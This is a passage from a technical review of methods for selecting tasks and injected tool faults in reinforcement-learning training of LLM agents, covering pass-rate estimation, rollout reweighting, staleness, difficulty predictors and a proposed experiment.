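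Suppose the agent's estimated pass rate on a fault is 30%, with a variance P of 0.2 in log-odds, and the agent then trains for 20 steps without meeting the fault. If Q, the variance added per step, is 0.02, P rises to 0.6. The agent then passes five of eight runs on the fault. The variance of that measurement, R, is also 0.6, so the gain K = P/(P + R) is 0.5, and the estimate moves halfway in log-odds toward the observed 62.5%, reaching 46%. If P had stayed at 0.2, K would have been 0.25 and the estimate would have risen only to 38%.

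In a maths test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the filter's predictions were off by about 0.15 on average and those of MoPPS by about 0.40. This gap overstates the filter's advantage, because MoPPS deliberately adds noise by predicting with a random draw. With the same 296,000 rollouts, the filter beat MoPPS by 1.7 points averaged over six benchmarks with the smallest model and by 1.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. The lead was 7.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but there the other methods with that budget got worse during training and the filter did not. Replacing the variable Q with a constant lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 72.6%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance in training.

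The filter predicts that uncertainty will grow but not whether scores will rise or fall, so its estimates will lag if the agent improves steadily. It also gives every question the same Q, although training the shop agent on timeouts should make its old timeout scores less certain than its old scores for wrong prices. A trainer could use results that training already produces to estimate a separate Q for each family of faults and to add a trend.

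### Using the current policy to correct old results

*DARE* keeps old rollouts and asks how likely the current policy would be to produce them. Each stored rollout receives the weight

w = (probability of the rollout under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that wrote it)

limited to between 1/55 and 55. The estimated pass rate is the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all the rollouts. If four of eight stored runs succeeded, and the shop agent is now three times as likely to act as it did in those four and half as likely to act as it did in the failures, the estimate rises from 50% to 12/14, or 86%.

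When a few rollouts have most of the weight, the estimate is based on very little evidence. *DARE* therefore computes the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which is 5.3 in this example. It accepts the estimate if this size is at least 3 and otherwise predicts the pass rate from similar questions. That threshold accepted 88.7% of the estimates. Accepting nearly all of them instead raised the average error from 0.189 to 0.219.

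Long runs are a serious obstacle for this method, because each weight is the product of the probability changes at every token the agent writes. Suppose the log-probability of each token shifts at random by about 0.05. Over 630 tokens, about the length of a maths answer in these tests, a typical weight changes by a factor of 3.5. If the shop agent writes 10,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a run, the factor is about 150, which is beyond the limit of 55. Most weights would then be at the upper or lower limit, and the effective sample size would often be close to one.

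Wu and colleagues' method, HIVE, uses the current policy with less computation. It first uses past results to make a shortlist of questions. The current model then processes each one without generating an answer, and HIVE keeps the half with the highest average entropy for training. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with HIVE averaged 59.7% using 3.9 million rollouts, compared with 58.6% using 6.3 million with GRESO, which relies on past results alone. In a small tool-calling test, HIVE scored 79.3% with 1.1 million rollouts and GRESO 79.0% with 1.4 million.

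The tool-calling questions contained no injected faults, and HIVE in this form couldn't rank faults because it reads only the request. The current policy could instead read a saved conversation that ends with the error message. The policy's uncertainty about its next action might then be informative about the fault, though high uncertainty is not the same as a 50% pass rate.

### What the remedies cost

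A simpler option is to rerun a sample of faults at intervals. If the trainer reruns 20 of the shop's 200 faults eight times each, every ten steps, each round takes 160 rollouts, or 0.6% of the rollouts in ten of Pu and colleagues' steps. Covering all 200 faults would take 100 steps, but each sample also shows how far pass rates have moved overall. The average change over 20 faults has a standard error of about 0.06, so a shift of 0.18 would stand out, and the trainer could add it to all the old scores.

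| Remedy | Extra rollouts | Other cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount | None | Negligible | Neglected faults keep their old scores |
| Kalman filter | None after a first group on each fault | Negligible | Lags behind steady improvement |
| Reweighting stored runs | None | Rereading eight runs of 100,000 tokens for each of 200 faults, 160 million tokens in all | Breaks down in long runs |
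| Rerunning a sample | 160 every ten steps | Negligible | Misleads if faults change at different speeds |
| Entropy under the current policy | None | 0.82 seconds per step in maths | Has to see the fault |

The sample can be small. The similarity-based estimator in the *DARE* comparison ran 256 questions at every step and was barely more accurate than MoPPS. At eight rollouts per question, that would come to 71% of one of Pu and colleagues' steps. For long agent runs, the Kalman filter with a small rotating sample looks like the best choice, because it needs few extra rollouts and the sample would reveal a general improvement that the filter had missed.

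### Faults that are too hard for now

Once a trainer drops a fault, its score is never updated. At the speed in the first example, a fault's pass rate rises from 1% to 20% in 38 steps. At 1%, the agent will very likely fail its first eight attempts, and a trainer who dropped the fault then would never see it become useful.

Each method here gives hard questions some chance of being selected again, but that chance can be very small. HIVE lowers a question's score after each uniform group, down to a floor of 0.01. If that floor gave a fault a 1% chance of selection at each step, the fault would have about a 60% chance of being retested at least once in a 90-step run. HIVE lowers the score more slowly after failures than after successes, since a failed question may become learnable.

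*DARE* draws questions with a weight proportional to (p(1−p))⁵⁰, where p is the estimated pass rate. A question at 20% therefore gets about two ten-billionths of the weight of one at 50%. Hard questions would be drawn only if the estimate were badly wrong or the medium ones ran out, although the paper says this weighting keeps easy and hard questions in training.

The Kalman filter scores a question by its expected learnability, averaged over the uncertainty in its pass rate. Zhu and colleagues argue that growing uncertainty raises the score of a neglected question until training selects it, but the score has a limit. A fault with an estimated pass rate of 2% starts with a score of 0.02 and can't exceed about 0.06, however long it is neglected. If enough other faults score higher, the trainer never returns to it.

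It is safer to reserve some rollouts for hard faults, whatever their scores. With enough machines, this takes little time. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a system that can run about 10,000 simulated environments at once. A team with that capacity could rerun all 200 of the shop's faults eight times each in parallel.

### Results that arrive late

Long rollouts add a further delay. In asynchronous training, some machines run the agent while others update the weights, so updates don't have to wait for the slowest run. By the time a result reaches the trainer, the policy that produced it may be several updates old.

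Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split this lag into generation lag, which builds up while the agent is still working, and waiting lag, which builds up while the finished run sits in a queue. If a shop run generates tokens at an even pace over six updates and then waits for four more, its tokens are on average 3 + 4 = 7 updates old. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter maths model, early learning was slower when training accepted older runs, most clearly when the age limit was eight updates.

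Li and colleagues warn that discarding the oldest runs may remove harder problems more often, because they take longer to finish. Their method, PACE, discards runs only when the queue is too long. It counts all the lag from waiting, but counts less of the lag from generation if the updated policy would still have been likely to write the opening of the run. PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training on maths with 47.1% less GPU time, and did better than unfiltered asynchronous training on multi-turn problems with tools.

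The delay itself is a minor problem for scoring faults. If the pass rate changes by 0.005 per update, a result that is eight updates old is off by 0.04, far less than the sampling error of one group. Discarding runs by age can do more harm. Suppose the agent passes half its runs under a fault, and the filter removes 40% of the failures, which tend to be long, but only 10% of the successes. The measured pass rate is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The trainer can avoid this error without extra runs by recording the result and policy version of every finished run, including those that training discards.

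## When a cheap prediction can replace runs

A prediction and a set of rollouts both estimate a pass rate imperfectly, so a trainer can compare them by finding how many rollouts would be as accurate as the prediction. The 25-fold saving that Krsteski and Meyer calculate doesn't show this, because they compare their predictor with ten rollouts per task, which give a far better estimate than the predictor does.

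### Converting a correlation into rollouts

Suppose the true pass rates in a pool of faults follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. Beta(1, 1) spreads them evenly from 0% to 100%, while Beta(4, 4) puts about two thirds of them between 33% and 67%. The accuracy of k rollouts per fault then follows in four steps:

1. Let V be the variance of the true pass rates across the pool. For a Beta distribution, the average of p(1−p) is (a + b) × V.
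2. The sampling error of k rollouts has an average variance of (a + b) × V / k, so the measured rates have a total variance of V × (1 + (a + b)/k).
3. The sampling error is unrelated to the true rate, so the covariance between measured and true rates is V.
4. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which simplifies to k / (k + a + b).

A predictor whose correlation with the true pass rate is r is as accurate as k rollouts when r² = k / (k + a + b). Solving for k gives its worth in rollouts:

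k = (a + b) × r² / (1 − r²)

| Correlation | Worth in rollouts, even spread | Worth in rollouts, Beta(4, 4) | Share of the possible gain in picking a top quarter, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 0.62 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 49% |

The last column shows how much true learnability the trainer gains over a random choice, assuming bell-shaped errors and a trainer who knows which predicted difficulty corresponds to a 50% pass rate. By the same measure, four rollouts per fault give 55% of the possible gain and two give 43%, but one gives none, because a single pass or fail can't show that a fault has medium difficulty. A weak prediction can therefore be more useful than one rollout for finding such faults, even though it estimates the pass rate less accurately.

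### Whether the prediction pays for itself

If pass rates are evenly spread, a prediction from Krsteski and Meyer's predictor, which has a correlation of 0.399 on familiar benchmarks, is about as informative as 0.4 of a rollout. Each prediction uses 40,000 tokens, which is also 0.4 of a 100,000-token rollout, so predicting is about as efficient as running the agent. On an unseen benchmark, the correlation is 0.225, and a prediction is only as informative as 0.1 of a rollout but uses four times as many tokens as that fraction would.

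The figure of 1.5 rollouts for Beta(4, 4) is probably too high, because it assumes that the correlation stays at 0.4 when the pass rates are closer together. If the predictor's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.24 and the prediction would be worth 0.5 rollouts. *ThinkPrior* gives evidence of such a fall on 250 maths questions. A smaller model's pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the main model's across all the questions, but only 0.38 across the 76 that the main model passed between about 18% and 82% of the time.

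The even spread is a reasonable guess for a real list of faults. With sampling noise subtracted from the pass counts that Mazumder and Lia report for 12 fault types, a + b is between 1.2 and 2.3 for four of their five agents and about 7 for the fifth. A correlation of 0.4 would then be worth between 0.2 and 1.3 rollouts.

The published correlations measure agreement with a difficulty averaged over 497 agents, and agreement with one particular agent's pass rates is probably lower. They are also rank correlations, but this matters little here, since for bell-shaped data a rank correlation of 0.399 corresponds to an ordinary one of 0.41.

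Run length has a larger effect on the break-even point. Runs on long command-line projects averaged 9.8 million tokens. If the predictor is as accurate on these projects, one prediction would replace 0.4 of a run, which uses over 90 times as many tokens as the prediction. A trainer can also keep using a difficulty prediction as the agent improves, whereas measured pass rates go out of date.

However, rollouts can also serve as training data, so for 200 faults on one task, prediction saves only the rollouts that would have been in uniform groups. It saves much more when the list is too long to run in full. Predicting all 23,000 of the shop's fault-task pairs would use as many tokens as 9,200 rollouts, a twentieth as many as eight rollouts per pair would use.

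### Placing the agent on the scale

Suppose a predictor ranks the shop's 200 faults perfectly from easiest to hardest. Early in training, the agent might pass the 20th fault half the time, and later it might pass the 150th half the time. Learnability peaks where the agent's ability matches the difficulty, so the ranking alone doesn't show which faults are worth training on. The trainer also needs the agent's ability, θ in the Rasch model. If the estimate of θ is off by one point, a fault with an expected pass rate of 50% has a true pass rate of 73% or 27%, and 79% of the maximum learnability. If the estimate is off by two points, the fault has 42% of the maximum.

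A few calibrating rollouts can supply θ. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) and Ge and colleagues choose each test run by its Fisher information, a measure of how much the result narrows down θ. Under the Rasch model, this is

information from one run = p(1−p)

where p is the predicted pass rate. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 16 runs near 50% give an error of 0.5 points. That assumes exact difficulties. With difficulties from a predictor whose correlation is 0.4, it would take about twice as many runs, each on a different fault. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, which used difficulties fitted to real results, choosing tasks this way and choosing them at random gave similar estimates by about 40 tasks. Forty runs are 2.5% of what it takes to screen the shop's faults once. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across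 Benchmarks* (2026) also takes the price of each test item into account, and reports about a tenfold saving in tokens.

Information and learnability have the same formula, so the runs that are best for calibration are also good for training. Ordinary training can therefore keep θ up to date without extra runs, and each new value of θ updates the scores of all 200 faults at once.

This works only if one number describes how well the agent handles every fault, which is doubtful. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more tolerant of tool faults. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, the Llama agent did far worse than the GPT-4.1 mini agent on timeouts, but on one kind of bad data it passed seven of ten scenarios, while the GPT-4.1 mini agent passed three. With so few scenarios, the difference on bad data could be due to chance. Still, estimating a separate ability for each family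 of faults seems safer. With ten families and about 32 runs for each, that would take about 320 runs.

### Using the prediction as a prior

Instead of choosing between predictions and runs, a trainer can use the prediction as the starting point of a sequential scheme and let results correct it. The conversion formula shows how much weight the prediction deserves. The pool itself counts as a + b runs and the prediction adds its own worth, so the prior should carry the weight of

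(a + b) / (1 − r²) runs

With an even spread and a correlation of 0.4, the prediction has the weight of 2.4 runs. If the calibrated prediction for a fault is 30%, the prior is Beta(0.7, 1.7). After the shop agent passes four of eight runs, the estimate is 45%, compared with 50% from a flat prior. The prediction therefore has little influence after one group of rollouts, so it is mainly useful for deciding which faults get a first group. To have the weight of nine runs, as in the earlier example of pooled odds, a prediction would need a correlation of 0.88.

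*ThinkPrior* tests this approach on maths. A 3-billion-parameter model tries each question 16 times, and its pass rate becomes a prior for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the weight of about four runs. Over 16 training runs per version, this prior reduced the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with a flat prior. Final accuracy was 0.7 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 3.5, so this is not clear evidence of a better model.

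The prior saves compute overall only if the trainer reuses it across enough training runs. Combined with dynamic sampling, it saved 875 rollouts per training run but took 4,000 answers from the smaller model to build. If the compute per answer is proportional to the number of parameters, two training runs would save enough to offset building the prior. For the shop agent, the same method would take 3,200 complete runs of a smaller agent, so a prior based on fault descriptions would take much less compute.

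The prior can also be badly wrong about individual questions. The smaller model always passed or always failed 21 of the 76 medium-difficulty questions. Filtering by its results would have removed more than a quarter of the most useful questions. *ThinkPrior* keeps every question in the pool, and by step 30 of one recorded run, training had used 69 of the 76.

Some predictors don't work until they have results from the current training run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) lists one with a warm-up of 100 steps, longer than Pu and colleagues' entire run.

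A prediction can also replace just the end of a run. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), the first rollouts on each task run to the end and serve as examples of success and failure. The trainer stops later rollouts once a predictor is confident of the result and uses the predicted result as the reward, so a wrong prediction produces a wrong reward. This method could still suit training on faults, because the prediction is based partly on how the agent responds to the error.

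### Whether better choices make a better agent

No published study appears to have tested a difficulty predictor on injected faults. *Bench2Robust* covers a similar subject, but its five-phase curriculum advances according to measured results instead of predictions. Most of the evidence on whether better selection improves the final agent also comes from tasks without injected faults. In maths, Zou and colleagues' division of rollouts and *DARE*'s more accurate estimates each produced small gains in final accuracy.

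The results are somewhat better for agents that use tools. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSched*, trained models on 2,550 tasks in 51 simulated environments. Their scheduler predicts how much the rewards on each task will vary, using past results on that task and on similar ones, so it needs no extra rollouts. It fills half of each batch with tasks of high predicted variance and half with tasks from environments that training has neglected. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model after 200 steps, averaged over three runs:

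| Choice of tasks | Mean reward variance | Environments per batch | Function calling | τ-bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.032 | 36.5 | 28.8 | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| High predicted variance only | 0.044 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Coverage only | 0.036 | 51.0 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 56.7 |
| Half of each | 0.043 | 46.0 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 58.0 |

Choosing only by predicted variance gave the most varied rewards but hardly improved on random choice. The same could happen with faults if the 50 highest-scoring faults were all timeouts. With both halves, the model was better after 40 steps than one trained on random choices was after 200. The gap remained at the end, so the benefit was more than faster learning, at least within 200 steps.

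Adapting tasks to the current agent seems to matter more than choosing them well once. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze an agent's failures during training and write new customer-service tasks aimed at them. In banking, the pass rate was 60.8%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO on the original tasks. When they instead wrote the tasks before training, based on the starting agent's failures, the pass rate was 56.7%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

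*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying injected faults. Its agent works as a courier in a simulated city, where streets may be blocked and the agent has to find a detour. After every 200 training runs, the method tests three skills, including recovery from obstacles, and gives the weakest more practice. After 100 updates, the courier earned 18% more than one trained on evenly sampled tasks and 10% more than one trained on a curriculum fixed at the start. The fixed curriculum therefore improved earnings by about 7% over even sampling. Each round of tests used 48 short runs, which added about 8% to the turns if every run reached its limit. So the best evidence for adapting practice to weaknesses comes from a method that measures them, and the measurement added few turns.

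Much larger gains are possible when most of the pool is useless for training. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a model learning to write code in less common programming languages scored 52.2% after training on random problems and 68.6% after training on problems chosen by difficulty. Without this selection, the vast majority of training samples gave no signal. Selection might help similarly with a list of mostly hopeless or harmless faults.

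### An experiment that would settle it

One experiment could combine the tests proposed for run counts and for learnability against fault effect, and extend them to all the scores, with the same compute budget for each.

1. Build a pool of 400 pairs from 20 faults and 20 tasks, including permanently blocked tools, and run the agent 64 times on each pair and each fault-free task (26,880 rollouts).
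2. Give every scoring method the same number of tokens per pair, first 40,000, then 200,000 and then 800,000. The methods are prediction, repeated runs, pooled runs, value error, branching, recovery scores, and runs with a prediction as the prior. Use new rollouts for scoring, and count the tokens needed to train any predictor or value function.
3. Let each method pick 100 pairs, and compare their true learnability and fault effect. For pairs of faults on the same task, also check how often the method identifies the harder one.
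4. Train three copies of the agent on each selection, with the same total compute, including the cost of scoring. Add copies trained on random pairs, and on the best pairs according to the 64 rollouts.
5. Test every copy on new tasks and new faults, both early in training and after the scores have levelled off, to separate faster learning from a better final agent.

Sixty-four rollouts are enough for the reference values. Their correlation with the true pass rates, by the conversion formula, is 0.98 if the true rates are evenly spread and 0.94 if they follow Beta(4, 4). With two trials per setting, as in *ReliabilityBench*, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured rates if the true rates were evenly spread.

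The token counts should come from the actual runs. Zou and colleagues count a continuation as half a rollout, which is reasonable for random restart points but too low for a fault near the start of a run.

The 64 rollouts measure only the starting agent, so the experiment should repeat a sample of them during training. Zhao and colleagues found 40 tasks on which their agent failed all 64 initial attempts. After 120 steps of plain GRPO, it passed 34.4% of attempts at those tasks.

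Training three copies for each of the nine selections at a single token budget would take about 73,000 GPU-hours if each run were as large as that of Pu and colleagues. It makes sense to start with the random pairs and the pairs chosen from all 64 rollouts, which would take about 16,000. If agents trained on these two sets performed equally well, the trainer could skip the other estimates of learnability. If agents trained on the pairs chosen from all 64 rollouts did clearly better, their lead would show how much a score that takes less compute could gain over random selection.
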